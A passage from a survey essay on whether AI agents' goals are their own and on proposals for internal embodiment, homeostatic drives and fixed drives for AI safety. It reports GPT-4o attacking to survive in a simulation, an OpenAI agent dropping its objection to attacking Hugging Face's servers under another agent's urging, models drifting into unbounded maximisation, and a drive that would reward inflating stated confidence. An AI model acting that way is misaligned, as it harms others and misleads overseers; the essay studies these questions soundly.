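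The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a thinking being without any senses, which he calls a pure thinker, is possible. Such a being could presumably think about numbers, logic or its own existence. If so, a language model's lack of senses does not in itself show that it cannot think or understand. Chalmers recognises that this does not prove that models do think. The argument also leaves open how a pure thinker could think about physical objects such as doorknobs.

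Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Karl Friston and colleagues defend a different requirement in *Generating meaning* (2024). They argue that understanding grows out of testing predictions by acting, which living things do in order to stay alive. On their account, a living thing learns a model of the world in order to control what happens to it. It has to predict what it will sense if it acts, then act and find out whether it was right. A system that only learns to continue recorded text never tests its predictions this way, so it may learn which events go together without learning what its own intervention would change.

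This objection is strong against a model that has only been through pretraining, but weaker against current agents, because developers also train them by letting them act. In one record of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, the model operated a program through its on-screen menus, saw that it had numbered a list in the wrong format, and went back to correct it. This taught it nothing new about grips or doorknobs, but if understanding comes from testing one's predictions, an agent could have some understanding of software without a body. Pezzulo and colleagues would have to argue that the tests count only when the agent's life depends on them, which brings back the argument from life.

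### Borrowed goals

Someone who thinks goals require drives and a body can accept all of these results and still deny that the goals belong to the agent. The user supplies the task, the developer trains the agent to be willing to do it, and the fear of death it seems to show in the grid simulation comes from human writing. The programming agent has nothing to do without a user's request and will usually pursue the opposite request just as readily, whereas a rat's hunger does not depend on instructions.

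Macrine (2026) hypothesizes that people attribute goals to language models because, for nearly all of human history, anything that could hold a conversation also had a body to maintain, could be harmed and persisted through time. On this account, people learned to treat fluent conversation as a sign of an agent with aims, and still do even when they know that a program has none of those properties. If this is correct, the impression that a language model wants something is poor evidence that it does. The hypothesis does not weaken the evidence from experiments that change an action's result and measure what the agent does next.

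Whether these goals are the agent's own depends less on their origin, as with a rat, than on whether the agent keeps them as circumstances change and gives up other things for them. Some of what post-training adds may pass that test. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's preferences were much alike before and after post-training, except that afterwards it consistently liked harmful activities less. The model also refused to help design features to exploit children, even though the user had given it the opposite goal. The goal behind that refusal is closer to a commitment than to a task, although the developer chose it.

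The agents' apparent wish to survive does much worse on this test. A single sentence about a game stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks. If that effect holds up in larger experiments, GPT-4o's aim to stay alive was suggested by the description of its situation and was not its own.

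## 2019 to 2026: proposals to give AI systems an internal body

If goals taken from a prompt or from human writing are only borrowed, an agent needs another source for goals of its own. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) suggested self-preservation. They objected that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They wanted a machine to have one standing goal, which was to keep itself in working order, as living things do.

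### Soft robots with something to protect

Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can tear and filling these materials with sensors. Engineers usually build robots to withstand knocks instead. In a passage that Nerdist quotes, Man and Damasio point to a rubbery electronic skin containing droplets of liquid metal. When the skin tears, the droplets rupture and change how well the surface conducts electricity, so a controller can detect the damage.

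Man and Damasio link damage to feeling through homeostasis. In organisms with minds, they argue, feelings express how well this regulation is going. A machine that regulated a vulnerable body might therefore, under certain conditions, acquire something equivalent to feeling, which would motivate it and give it a new way to evaluate its own behaviour. They also expect such machines to work better across a range of environments, which is a version of the competence claim.

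Softness adds something to a sensor because a torn skin may sense less than an intact one, so the damage the robot detects is also a loss to the robot. But the skin alone cannot make the robot protect it. If the controller ignores the signal, detecting a tear has no effect on the robot's behaviour. Somebody has to program or train the robot to avoid tears, and an enactivist would add that the robot did not make its own skin.

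### Damasio's case for the body

Damasio has since become more confident that consciousness depends on a living body. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), a September interview, he says that consciousness comes from homeostatic feelings such as hunger and pain. He thinks Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was wrong to place its origin in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. He recalls Crick telling him repeatedly that something so distinguished had to come from there. Damasio's main evidence is a series of patients who had completely lost consciousness. All of them had damage to the brainstem, where signals from the heart, lungs and gut enter the brain. He says large injuries to the cortex also impair consciousness, but not in the same way.

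Damasio's latest book adds an argument from anatomy, which the neuroscientist David Eagleman describes in a review, *'I feel, therefore I am'* (2026). The nerves that carry sight and sound have thick insulation, while most of those that monitor the body's interior are bare. Chemicals in the blood can act on these bare nerves directly, and Damasio thinks this contact helps produce the felt quality of pain, nausea or relief.

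In the brainstem cases, the damage may end consciousness because the brainstem contains the systems that keep the cortex awake, even if consciousness arises elsewhere. And even if human consciousness does grow out of bodily feeling, other possible kinds may not need to. Damasio seems to accept this second point. According to Shermer's *Why Consciousness Needs a Body* (2026), Damasio allows for a form of machine consciousness, though one fundamentally different from ours.

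The ownership claim could use feeling as its criterion. A goal would then be an agent's own if success or failure feels like something to the agent, regardless of where the goal came from. No experiment can yet detect such feeling in a machine, though experimenters can test whether vulnerability changes how well a machine performs.

### A classifier that eats digits

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a version of the idea in software. They objected that the regulated values in earlier "homeostatic" systems were arbitrary, because straying from them did not affect how the system operated. Their network could change its own ability to learn.

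The network's task was to recognise handwritten digits. Like any such network, it adjusted its weights after each example, by an amount that depended on a number called the learning rate. With a low rate, a network learns slowly but steadily. With a high rate, it picks up new patterns quickly and forgets old ones as fast. Man and colleagues treated the digits as food: 5 to 9 raised the learning rate and 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network chose whether to eat the digit in front of it:

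1. It classified the digit, say as a 7, and inferred that eating it would raise the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0055.
2. It trained a simulated copy of itself on recent images at 0.0055, and another at 0.005.
3. If the copy with the new rate classified those images more accurately, the network adopted that rate. Otherwise it left the digit alone.

The experimenters then made the environment unstable by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that, for instance, every image of a 0 counted as a 9. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random, running each 20 times. When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network did slightly better. With a swap every 100 images, its performance fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. The self-regulating network also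 raised its learning rate when a stable period gave way to an unstable one, but tended to keep the rate high after stability returned.

Man and colleagues attribute this to the network having "skin in the game". A simpler explanation is that only this network could test a new learning rate on recent data. A control network that ate no digits but tried a learning rate one step higher and one step lower each time would have had the same advantage and more freedom to use it. A constant rate higher than 0.005 might also have handled the fastest changes. Testing two copies also adds training. With a memory of 100 images and a choice every 100 images, the network does about three times as much training as the other two.

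The vulnerability may be weaker than the description suggests. In Man and colleagues' pseudocode, the learning rate moves in the direction the network predicted, whatever the digit really was. A network that mistakes a 7 for a 2 tests a lower rate and, if it adopts any change, gets that lower rate. Misreading a digit therefore never exposes the network to that digit's real effect. The learning rate also has no set point, so it isn't a drive as homeostatic reinforcement learning defines one. The experiment shows that a learner in a changing world benefits from adjusting how fast it learns, which engineers could pursue without the language of need. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of each weight's adjustments.

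### Internal embodiment for language models

Damasio also co-wrote the embodiment paper by Kadambi and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2025 and was published in the journal *Neuron* in April 2026. It extends the argument from robots to multimodal language models, which process images or sound as well as text. Kadambi and colleagues want such models to have hidden variables for energy, thermal stress and arousal that change over time and alter how rewarding different outcomes are. Information would also flow backward, from a network's later layers to its input, so the model could monitor, predict and adjust its own state. Training would mix ordinary data with simulated internal signals.

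Kadambi and colleagues think that signals from inside the body differ from other data. Air temperature can change by tens of degrees without much harm, but a person's core temperature has to stay within a narrow range, so the brain must treat a small error there as urgent. A model without such signals has nothing it must regulate to keep operating. They expect internal embodiment to improve how models generalise to new situations, understand physical scenes and read people's intentions. They also hope it will make models less indifferent to harm.

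Kadambi and colleagues give the example of someone at dinner asking where the salt is. A human guest registers where she is sitting, how to grip a salt shaker and that the question is really a request. They claim that the question triggers none of these representations in models without internal and external embodiment. That seems too strong, at least for the request, because a model can learn from text alone that people who ask this at dinner want the salt. Researchers could probe a model's activations to investigate whether it also represents grips and positions.

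Kadambi and colleagues cite evidence from smaller systems. Networks that had to predict their own internal activity while classifying images ended up with simpler weights and performed better. In other work, simulated agents helped one another only when each agent's internal state was linked to the other's. But the self-predicting networks had no internal variable to keep within limits, and the simulated agents were reinforcement learners, not language models. Kadambi and colleagues say that nobody had yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to language models.

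### The point-light test

Kadambi and colleagues' most concrete example of a failure uses a point-light display, in which about a dozen dots mark the main joints of a human body and everything else is dark. People see a person at once, especially if the dots move. The researchers showed models a single still frame, with the figure's limbs extended to make it easier to recognise.

| Image | Model | Result |
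|---|---|---|
| Upright | Gemini 2.0 | Called the dots a constellation |
| Upright | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro | Much better at recognising a body |
| Rotated by 20 degrees | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recognition disrupted in all three |

The introduction says the constellation answer was given for a slightly rotated image, but the figure pairs it with the upright one. The images are illustrations rather than an experiment with a success rate, though Kadambi and colleagues add that models do far worse than people on a separate benchmark of moving displays.

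People still recognise a human figure when they tilt their heads by 20 degrees, so the models evidently lacked something, but it is hard to see why that would be hunger or body temperature. Gemini improved from one version to the next with no reported addition of an internal body, and Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to fix such errors. Developers could test this by adding rotated dot figures to the training images. If recognition then became reliable, that would show the models had lacked visual experience.

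Kadambi and colleagues connect the test to the body by arguing that people recognise others' movements by drawing on their own expertise in moving. Some brain areas are active both when a person acts and when she watches someone else do the same thing. This could explain part of the human advantage, but it concerns limbs and muscles, which mostly belong to external embodiment. It also fits poorly with their remark that even newborns can pick out a human body from such dots, since newborns have had very little practice at moving. The test is therefore relevant to how models perceive bodies and movement, but it gives almost no support to adding internal needs. To support that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same images, give only one of them regulated internal variables, and find that it was better at recognising human bodies in the dots.

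The benchmarks that Kadambi and colleagues propose come closer to testing the claim. Besides the test in which a model must neglect its task to rest or find food, they suggest placing several models together so that one's internal state affects another's, and checking whether the models share resources. They also warn against relying on what a model says about itself. A model may say it is tired only because those are the most likely next words. DeepSeek's model commonly answered "ChatGPT" when asked what it was, presumably for the same reason.

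### Three principles and four requirements

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), by Diego Candia-Rivera of the Paris Brain Institute, gives the most detailed design. Candia-Rivera starts by distinguishing interoception from telemetry, such as a temperature reading that only appears on a maintenance screen. Maimon, Wald and colleagues make the same distinction in *INTERO*, a vocabulary for describing robots' internal signals. They call an internal variable interoceptive if the system monitors it and can use it to adjust its own operation. The variable can be physical, such as motor strain, or computational, such as the time taken to reach a decision.

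Candia-Rivera organises his design around three principles. The first is homeostasis, which here means keeping internal variables within a viable range, and the second is allostasis. The third, the enactive principle, has the agent actively gather information, including how its internal variables respond to its actions.

Under this framework, an agent must meet four measurable requirements to count as interoceptive. It must estimate its internal state accurately over time and keep its internal variables within their bounds when disturbed. It must also track its uncertainty and let this affect how it learns, explores or decides. The fourth requirement is that it can change its subgoals when its internal state deviates, instead of relying only on external reward. A Roomba arguably meets crude forms of all but the uncertainty requirement, which shows how much of the framework's novelty depends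 on that one.

The homeostatic part changes the reward:

r = r_task − λ × c

Here r_task is the reward for the task, c is the penalty for leaving the viable range and λ is its weight. If there are several variables, c is a weighted sum of their deviations. Unlike the drive formula, this one penalises the agent's current condition rather than rewarding an improvement, and it uses a range instead of a single set point.

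In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot's motor should stay below 70°C. The robot can climb a steep ramp or take a longer, gentler route and deliver the parcel later. Let c be the number of degrees by which the motor exceeds 70°C, and let λ be 0.5.

| Route | Task reward | Motor temperature | Internal cost, λ × c | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 10 | 78°C | 4 | 6 |
| Longer route | 7 | 66°C | 0 | 7 |

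The robot should take the ramp if only the task counts, but the internal penalty reverses that decision. If λ were below 0.375, the ramp would still be the better choice.

Candia-Rivera suggests that this arrangement may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability, but subtraction alone doesn't ensure this. If an urgent parcel is worth 12, the ramp gives 12 − 4 = 8 and the robot overheats its motor. To prevent this, the penalty has to rise without limit near a dangerous temperature, or a separate rule has to forbid the action. His full design includes such a rule, which puts stability ahead of any gains from exploring when the agent is near its limits.

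Like a drive, the internal penalty is formally just part of the reward. The agent would make the same choice if an engineer subtracted 4 points for motor wear, and the engineer could make that penalty depend on temperature too.

### A calculated gut feeling

For the allostatic principle, Candia-Rivera defines a signal that he compares to a gut feeling. The agent predicts the results of its current policy and adds up the predicted threats to its viable range, giving less weight to later ones. If the robot's motor is at 60°C with a limit of 70°C, and the robot predicts 66, 72 and 76°C over the next three steps, the last two exceed the limit by 2 and 6 degrees. With a discount factor of 0.9, the signal is 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 6, or about 6. The robot can then slow down before its motor overheats.

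The signal changes settings such as how much risk the agent takes or how much it explores, but it doesn't replace the agent's objective. In Candia-Rivera's framework, a deteriorating internal state can make an agent stick to what it knows, which suits an overheating robot, or search for new resources, which suits a robot that knows of no charger. Because the framework permits both responses, the designer must specify in advance which one a particular design should produce. Otherwise, either result would fit, and a test could not count against the design.

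Candia-Rivera proposes a demanding test of whether the three principles depend on one another. Experimenters would compare agents that follow one, two or all three principles under simultaneous disturbances and changing conditions. He predicts that the agent that follows all three will do better than the principles' separate contributions would suggest, because limits make exploration safer and exploration improves the agent's estimate of its limits. He reports no such trial.

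### Uncertainty and need

All three later proposals treat the agent's knowledge of its own competence as part of its body, though in different ways. UCLA Health's summary of Kadambi and colleagues' work lists uncertainty and confidence among the candidate variables, and Candia-Rivera includes uncertainty alongside energy and motor strain. Man and colleagues' network regulates how readily it revises what it has learned. Uncertainty is the variable least like hunger, but it is the most relevant to language models, which have no motors and do give wrong answers with confidence.

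An uncertainty estimate can be right or wrong, whereas hunger is something to reduce. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Whether 80% is high or low doesn't affect how good the estimate is. Suppose a developer gives a model a drive to keep its uncertainty below 20%, and the model meets a question on which it is 60% sure of its answer. It could satisfy the drive by looking up the answer, but also by moving on to an easier question or simply raising its stated confidence to 90%. Such a drive therefore gives an agent a motive to be overconfident.

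Unmet needs also accumulate. A robot that skips a recharge begins its next job with less energy, and if it keeps skipping them, it eventually can't do any job. A language model's uncertainty about one question need not affect the next, and a wrong answer doesn't reduce its ability to answer. A developer could change this, for instance by making the model's access to computing time depend on its record of errors, but the developer would then be setting the viable range by rule, as Ashby did when he chose which variables were essential to his homeostat.

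Candia-Rivera tries to avoid the problem by counting uncertainty as a threat only where it endangers the agent's viability. A delivery robot could ignore uncertainty about the colour of a door but act on uncertainty about whether its battery will last. This is sensible, but a robot needs only a task and some foresight to do it, as the can-collecting example showed. The approach gives little guidance for a chatbot, because its errors about medicine or law endanger the user without disrupting its own operation.

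Ordinary methods already deal with much of this. *Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence by dividing a model's scores by a number that developers fit on questions with known answers. If the scores of two possible answers differ by 3, the model assigns the higher-scoring one a probability of about 95%. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces this to about 82%. The model can then use the corrected probability to decide whether to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and "I don't know" earns nothing, it should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. Iacoboni may be right that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, but an external penalty like this one can still give it an effective reason.

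A regulated internal variable might help where errors come in runs. Several surprising failures in a row can mean that the world has changed, and an agent that became more cautious for a while would benefit even before it had identified the change. An artificial hormone could carry that caution from one question to the next, but so could a running average of recent errors. A useful test would compare a model that has the internal variable with one that has the running average, temperature scaling and a rule for abstaining.

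None of these proposals includes that comparison. Man and colleagues built a system, but they measured its accuracy, not its calibration, and tested it only on two sets of small images. Kadambi and colleagues describe what to build and how to test it. Candia-Rivera recommends comparing his design with standard models that track uncertainty, including versions in which uncertainty does not affect an internal state. Until someone does this, his claim that internal regulation would produce better-calibrated agents is a reasonable hypothesis without direct evidence.

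### If needs brought feelings

Man and Damasio present feeling as an advantage, but the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers it a reason to stop such research. Metzinger (2013) proposed a "principle of negative synthetic phenomenology" for robotics: roughly, nobody should create, or risk creating, conscious suffering in machines without very good reason. In 2021 he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

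His argument rests on four conditions that he says a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a model of itself that it experiences as itself. Some of its states must have a negative value that it wants to escape. And it must be unable to recognise these states as mere representations, so that it cannot detach itself from the pain and observe it as a signal. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine meets all four conditions, and software is easy to copy, so one mistake could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

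An internal body seems to supply at least functional versions of two conditions. A persistent model of the agent's own state resembles a self-model, and a penalty for leaving the viable range resembles a negative value. Most of any harm might occur during training, because a learner discovers its limits by repeatedly crossing them, and researchers may simulate large numbers of learners, as Keramati and Gutkin did. This is no cause for concern if the deviations are only numbers, but if they felt like anything, developers would routinely be causing distress long before they had a finished product.

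The most common reply is that machines can't suffer because they have no bodies. The journalist Michael Pollan makes this argument in KIOS's *Michael Pollan says AI may 'think' — but it will never be conscious* (2026). He ties feelings to vulnerability and to having a body that can be hurt, and calls any feelings a chatbot reports weightless. This argument doesn't rule out suffering in the robots Man and Damasio propose, because those robots would have bodies that can be hurt.

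In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith says that AI agents can do extraordinary things without having the beginnings of an inner life. He thinks consciousness requires a particular kind of nervous system, one that produces large-scale rhythmic activity like that in a recording of brain waves. Adding an energy variable to a language model would not provide this. If he is right, this kind of internal body carries little risk of suffering, but it also can't produce the feelings that Man and Damasio hoped would make a machine care.

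Candia-Rivera treats interoception purely as a regulatory function and denies that his design implies subjective experience. That is a fair description of his aims, but whether a system feels anything doesn't depend on what its designer intended. Anyone who accepts Damasio's view that feelings arise from regulating a vulnerable body has some reason to worry that a close enough imitation of that process might also produce feelings.

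Man and colleagues address a different danger, that robots bent on self-preservation might harm people. They cite Man and Damasio's suggestion to give such robots more feelings, so that the robots can understand the feelings of others. This could protect people, but it would make Metzinger's problem worse, because a robot that shares the distress of others has another way to suffer.

*Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, by the pseudonymous blogger The Good Determinist (2026), proposes a more cautious course. The Good Determinist argues that consciousness has no value in itself, apart from what a being experiences, so there is no duty to create more of it. Since nobody has shown that feeling requires biology, the blogger wants developers to leave out the functions that seem to bring consciousness in animals. That would include much of what Kadambi and colleagues and Candia-Rivera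 want to add. On present evidence, agents seem to lose little without these functions, because a penalty for errors and a well-calibrated estimate of uncertainty may serve the same purpose. If a fair comparison showed that internal needs made agents more capable, the loss would look much larger, and developers would have a commercial reason to build these functions.

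## 2022 to 2026: fixed drives as a way to keep AI within bounds

Man and Damasio wanted to give machines needs so that they would look after themselves, and Candia-Rivera wants to do so to make them more stable. Other researchers hope that built-in drives could control what a machine comes to want. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, yet most go on eating, sleeping and looking after their young. In the same way, a few drives that learning could not alter might keep a capable AI system's aims acceptable. This ambitious version of the safety claim depends heavily on a theory of how the brain governs itself.

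### A learner with a built-in teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up over 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its wiring, and it supplies the rewards and other signals that teach the learning subsystem. According to an essay on the theory in the magazine Asterisk, these signals are why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure.

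In *Book review*, which discusses a work on the hypothalamus, Byrnes writes one of these innate rules as computer code. If the animal is about to starve, the rule lowers its sex drive, makes it more tolerant of pain, produces hunger and increases the reward for eating. The increased reward changes what the animal learns as well as what it does now. In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes argues that such rules need not compare a variable with a set point, using the example of a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that drive hunger. In 2015, Yiming Chen and colleagues found that these neurons become less active within seconds when a hungry mouse detects food, before it has eaten.

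It is harder to explain how a fixed circuit can reward something the animal has to learn about. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a hawk. The genome cannot wire the running circuit to the cortical neurons that represent hawks, because it cannot specify in advance which neurons those will be. Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem therefore needs its own simple vision, which a structure in the midbrain provides. But people also feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, and no simple detector could pick out such a colleague.

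Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors bridge this gap. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one action the steering subsystem is about to take, such as producing goosebumps or tears. Connections that improve the prediction survive and the others weaken. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. An innate circuit may trigger it when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. An assessor that learns to predict this response can come to react to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, so that the person eventually laughs at a joke.

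The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored detailed instructions there. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway. Fruit flies provide better evidence. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations, so even a fly seems to have many teaching signals instead of one general reward. According to the essay in Asterisk, which supports the theory, nobody has validated its details, and doing so would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

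### The salt-starved rats

Byrnes has several times discussed an experiment by Robinson and Berridge in which an innate need changed how rats responded to a learned cue. At first the rats avoided a lever that signalled very salty water, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. After injections that made them short of salt, they jumped on the lever and gnawed it.

The rats' behaviour makes sense if they had learned which taste the lever predicted, and a separate system scored that taste according to the state of the body. If they had stored only how bad the lever was, they would have stayed away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor predicts the taste of salt on a scale from 0 to 1 and closes half of the remaining gap at each pairing. Over four pairings, its prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94. If the steering subsystem scores salt at −10 when the body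 has enough sodium and +10 when it doesn't, the lever's value changes from −9.4 before the injections to +9.4 afterwards, without the rat learning anything new.

Recordings from the brain support the second step. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salt pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its normal level when the rats had enough sodium. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those for sugar. The effect on behaviour also doesn't depend on levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier experiments in which rats tasted a sour or bitter flavour mixed with salt. When they were later short of sodium, they sought out and drank the flavoured liquid, even though it no longer contained salt and they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. These results fit Frederick Toates's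 proposal from the 1980s, recounted in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), that the pull of a learned cue depends on the body's current state.

Byrnes thinks this case shows that a genome can give a learning brain a goal before the brain has met a situation where the goal is needed. This appeals to anyone who wants an AI system to respond well to situations missing from its training. However, salt may be an unusually easy case. The researchers who recorded the dopamine neurons knew of no other food that changes from a punishment to a reward depending on the body's state. The tongue also has receptors for sodium, so the steering subsystem can recognise salt without the cortex.

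Moreover, the rats responded to a cue. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares them with Dickinson and Balleine's animals, which had to experience an outcome in a new state before they would work harder for it. An innate drive may therefore immediately change what attracts an animal but take longer to change its plans. AI systems that act through long plans would need their plans to change too.

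### An intrinsic cost that training cannot change

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, built fixed drives into the design he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Asterisk's essay notes that his design substantially overlaps with Byrnes's picture of the brain. LeCun's agent uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost. The cost of a predicted state s has two parts:

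C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which measures the agent's immediate discomfort. Designers write it, and training cannot change it. It could rise when the agent's energy is low, as hunger does, or fall when people nearby seem happy. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The critic can improve with experience, but LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost itself fixed to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction.

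Even when the drives are fixed, their influence on the agent's choices can change. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives, and another module, the configurator, can adjust the weights so that the agent attends to different things at different times. Suppose a robot can take a short route that means brushing against a child, with an intrinsic cost of 8 and a predicted later cost of 2, or a longer route with costs of 0 and 5. The totals are 10 and 5, so it takes the longer route. If the configurator lowers the weight of the drive against touching people from 1 to 0.2, the short route costs only 1.6 + 2 = 3.6, and the robot takes it even though the drive itself has not changed. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for some drives, but the agent would then be less able to concentrate on other things.

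The intrinsic cost also depends on the agent's perception, which is learned. For example, a drive that responds to joy in nearby people works only as well as the system that recognises joy. If that system mistakes a frightened grin for a happy one, the fixed cost function rewards the agent for frightening people. Thought Assessors are meant to solve this problem in the brain, but LeCun's design does not remove it.

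### Social drives for a brain-like AI

Byrnes expects developers eventually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, using a design like the brain's. The system would learn continuously by reinforcement, directed by a steering subsystem. He sorts the drives it might have into three groups. The first contains drives that may be necessary for the system to become intelligent, such as curiosity. The second contains optional drives that people happen to have, such as hunger, disgust, sympathy and guilt. The third contains any other drive a developer might invent, such as one to increase a bank balance.

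Byrnes thinks that developers will combine the first and third groups, because this is the easiest way to produce impressive results. A drive to increase a bank balance would work well until the system became capable of borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. He expects that sympathy would not appear by itself as the system grew more intelligent. As evidence, he cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about honour without being motivated by it.

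In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes distinguishes "controlled AGI", which would aim at what its developers specifically intended, from "social-instinct AGI", which would have drives modelled on those behind human sympathy and fairness. Social-instinct AGI would form its own moral outlook from these drives, much as people do. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* describes his wider work as an attempt to understand the algorithms behind human motivation and ethics well enough to avoid building "AGI sociopaths".

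Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase contact when the mouse is reunited with others. An engineer could imitate this homeostatic drive for company with the drive formula, but an agent that wants company would not necessarily care how its companions are doing. Even if researchers filled that gap, the essay in Asterisk concedes that the theory would be of little use to AI safety if language models could become generally intelligent without a brain-like architecture.

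### Knowing and caring

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador proposes that AI safety should learn from biological brains, in which a small set of drives keeps lasting control of a much larger cognitive system. Language models learn mostly from text, and a final round of training then rewards helpful, harmless behaviour. Zador calls the result of that round a veneer that can easily come off.

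Zador separates knowing from caring. A system *knows* that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and *cares* if the fact changes what it does. His example is an OpenAI agent that objected to attacking Hugging Face's servers, then dropped its objection when another agent urged it on. Researchers could test the distinction by using a probe to look for knowledge of harm, then altering the representation to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

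By this definition, though, the agent in the example may have cared a little. If it hesitated when it recognised the harm, that fact briefly changed what it did before persuasion outweighed it. The strength and durability of caring therefore matter as much as its presence. This fits Zador's appeal to hunger, since nobody can talk a starving animal out of being hungry. But an engineer could give an AI system a permanent signal against causing harm without giving it a need for energy, so the comparison with hunger supports making the signal permanent more than it supports giving the system biological needs.

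### Enough of several things

A drive can also restrain an agent if it can be satisfied. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö object to agents that maximise a single quantity without limit. They recommend giving an agent several goals to balance, each with a target amount. This requires a differently shaped reward, but not a body or a theory of the brain.

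Two simple reward curves, with invented numbers, show the difference. One agent's reward is x, the amount of some good it has. The other agent has a set point of 10, and its reward is −(x − 10)².

| Amount of the good | Reward for the maximiser | Reward with a set point of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 |
| 5 | 5 | −25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | −25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −980,100 |

Each agent now chooses between 10 units for certain and a drastic plan with a 10% chance of 1,000 units and a 90% chance of none. The maximiser values the drastic plan at 100 on average, ten times as much as the safe choice. The bounded agent values the safe choice at 0 and the drastic plan at −98,100 on average. Most of that loss comes from the penalty for having too much, but the agent would still refuse the plan without that penalty, because the 90% chance of getting nothing lowers the plan's average value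 by 90.

Having several goals restrains an agent further. Suppose an agent has ten hours to gather food, at two units an hour, and water, at one unit an hour. If its reward is the total number of units, it gathers 20 units of food and no water. If its target is six units of each, it spends three hours on food and six on water, and gathering more in the last hour earns no reward. For things without a natural target, such as money, Pihlakas and Pyykkö suggest diminishing returns, in which each extra unit adds less reward than the one before.

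A bounded agent can still have a reason to go too far in protecting what it has. If it has a 1% chance of losing all ten units, its expected loss is 1. Seizing a neighbour's store as a reserve might cut that chance to 0.1% and the expected loss to 0.1, a gain of 0.9. An agent with no other goals should therefore seize the store, but one that also aims to keep good relations with the neighbour should not if the seizure would mean a loss of 2 on that goal. So setting a target amount for each goal prevents such behaviour only if the agent has the right goals.

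One commenter in the forum thread *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* considers it hopeless to build a very capable AI that doesn't want anything badly. The commenter argues that a system with a superhuman ability to get things done must push hard on the world, and is dangerous unless its goal is compatible with human survival. But an agent can push hard without pushing forever. A surgeon, for example, may need extraordinary skill and still stop when the operation is over. The objection is stronger against goals that never end, such as keeping a whole country healthy, because some small risk always remains and the agent can do more to reduce it.

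### Language models on the bounded benchmarks

Pihlakas and Pyykkö built eight small environments to test whether agents can keep to such goals. The tasks include keeping a need near its target, balancing several objectives, and not using up a shared resource. An agent can fail by continuing to collect something it already has enough of, or by pursuing one objective at the expense of the rest.

In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues later gave language models simplified, text-based tasks of this kind. The models appeared to understand the goals and often began well, and in some runs they succeeded to the end. In other runs, particularly those with several objectives, they behaved well for a while, then began to maximise one quantity without limit, ignoring its target and the other objectives. After that, they usually did not recover.

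Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that the models have an underlying bias toward maximising a single quantity, although they appear balanced. Another possible explanation is that the models imitated their own earlier actions. In the goal-drift experiments with share portfolios, agents drifted more as the record of their past actions grew, and a long record of gathering one thing might similarly lead a model to keep gathering it. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters could periodically replace the record with a short statement of the current amounts and targets. If the failures disappeared, the record would be the more likely cause.

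In either case, the results count against simply telling a language model to aim for enough of several things. They are weaker evidence about training with a bounded reward, because the models in these tasks got their targets from the instructions and had not been trained on such rewards. It is a separate question whether a bounded reward also makes an agent less likely to tamper with the reward signal.

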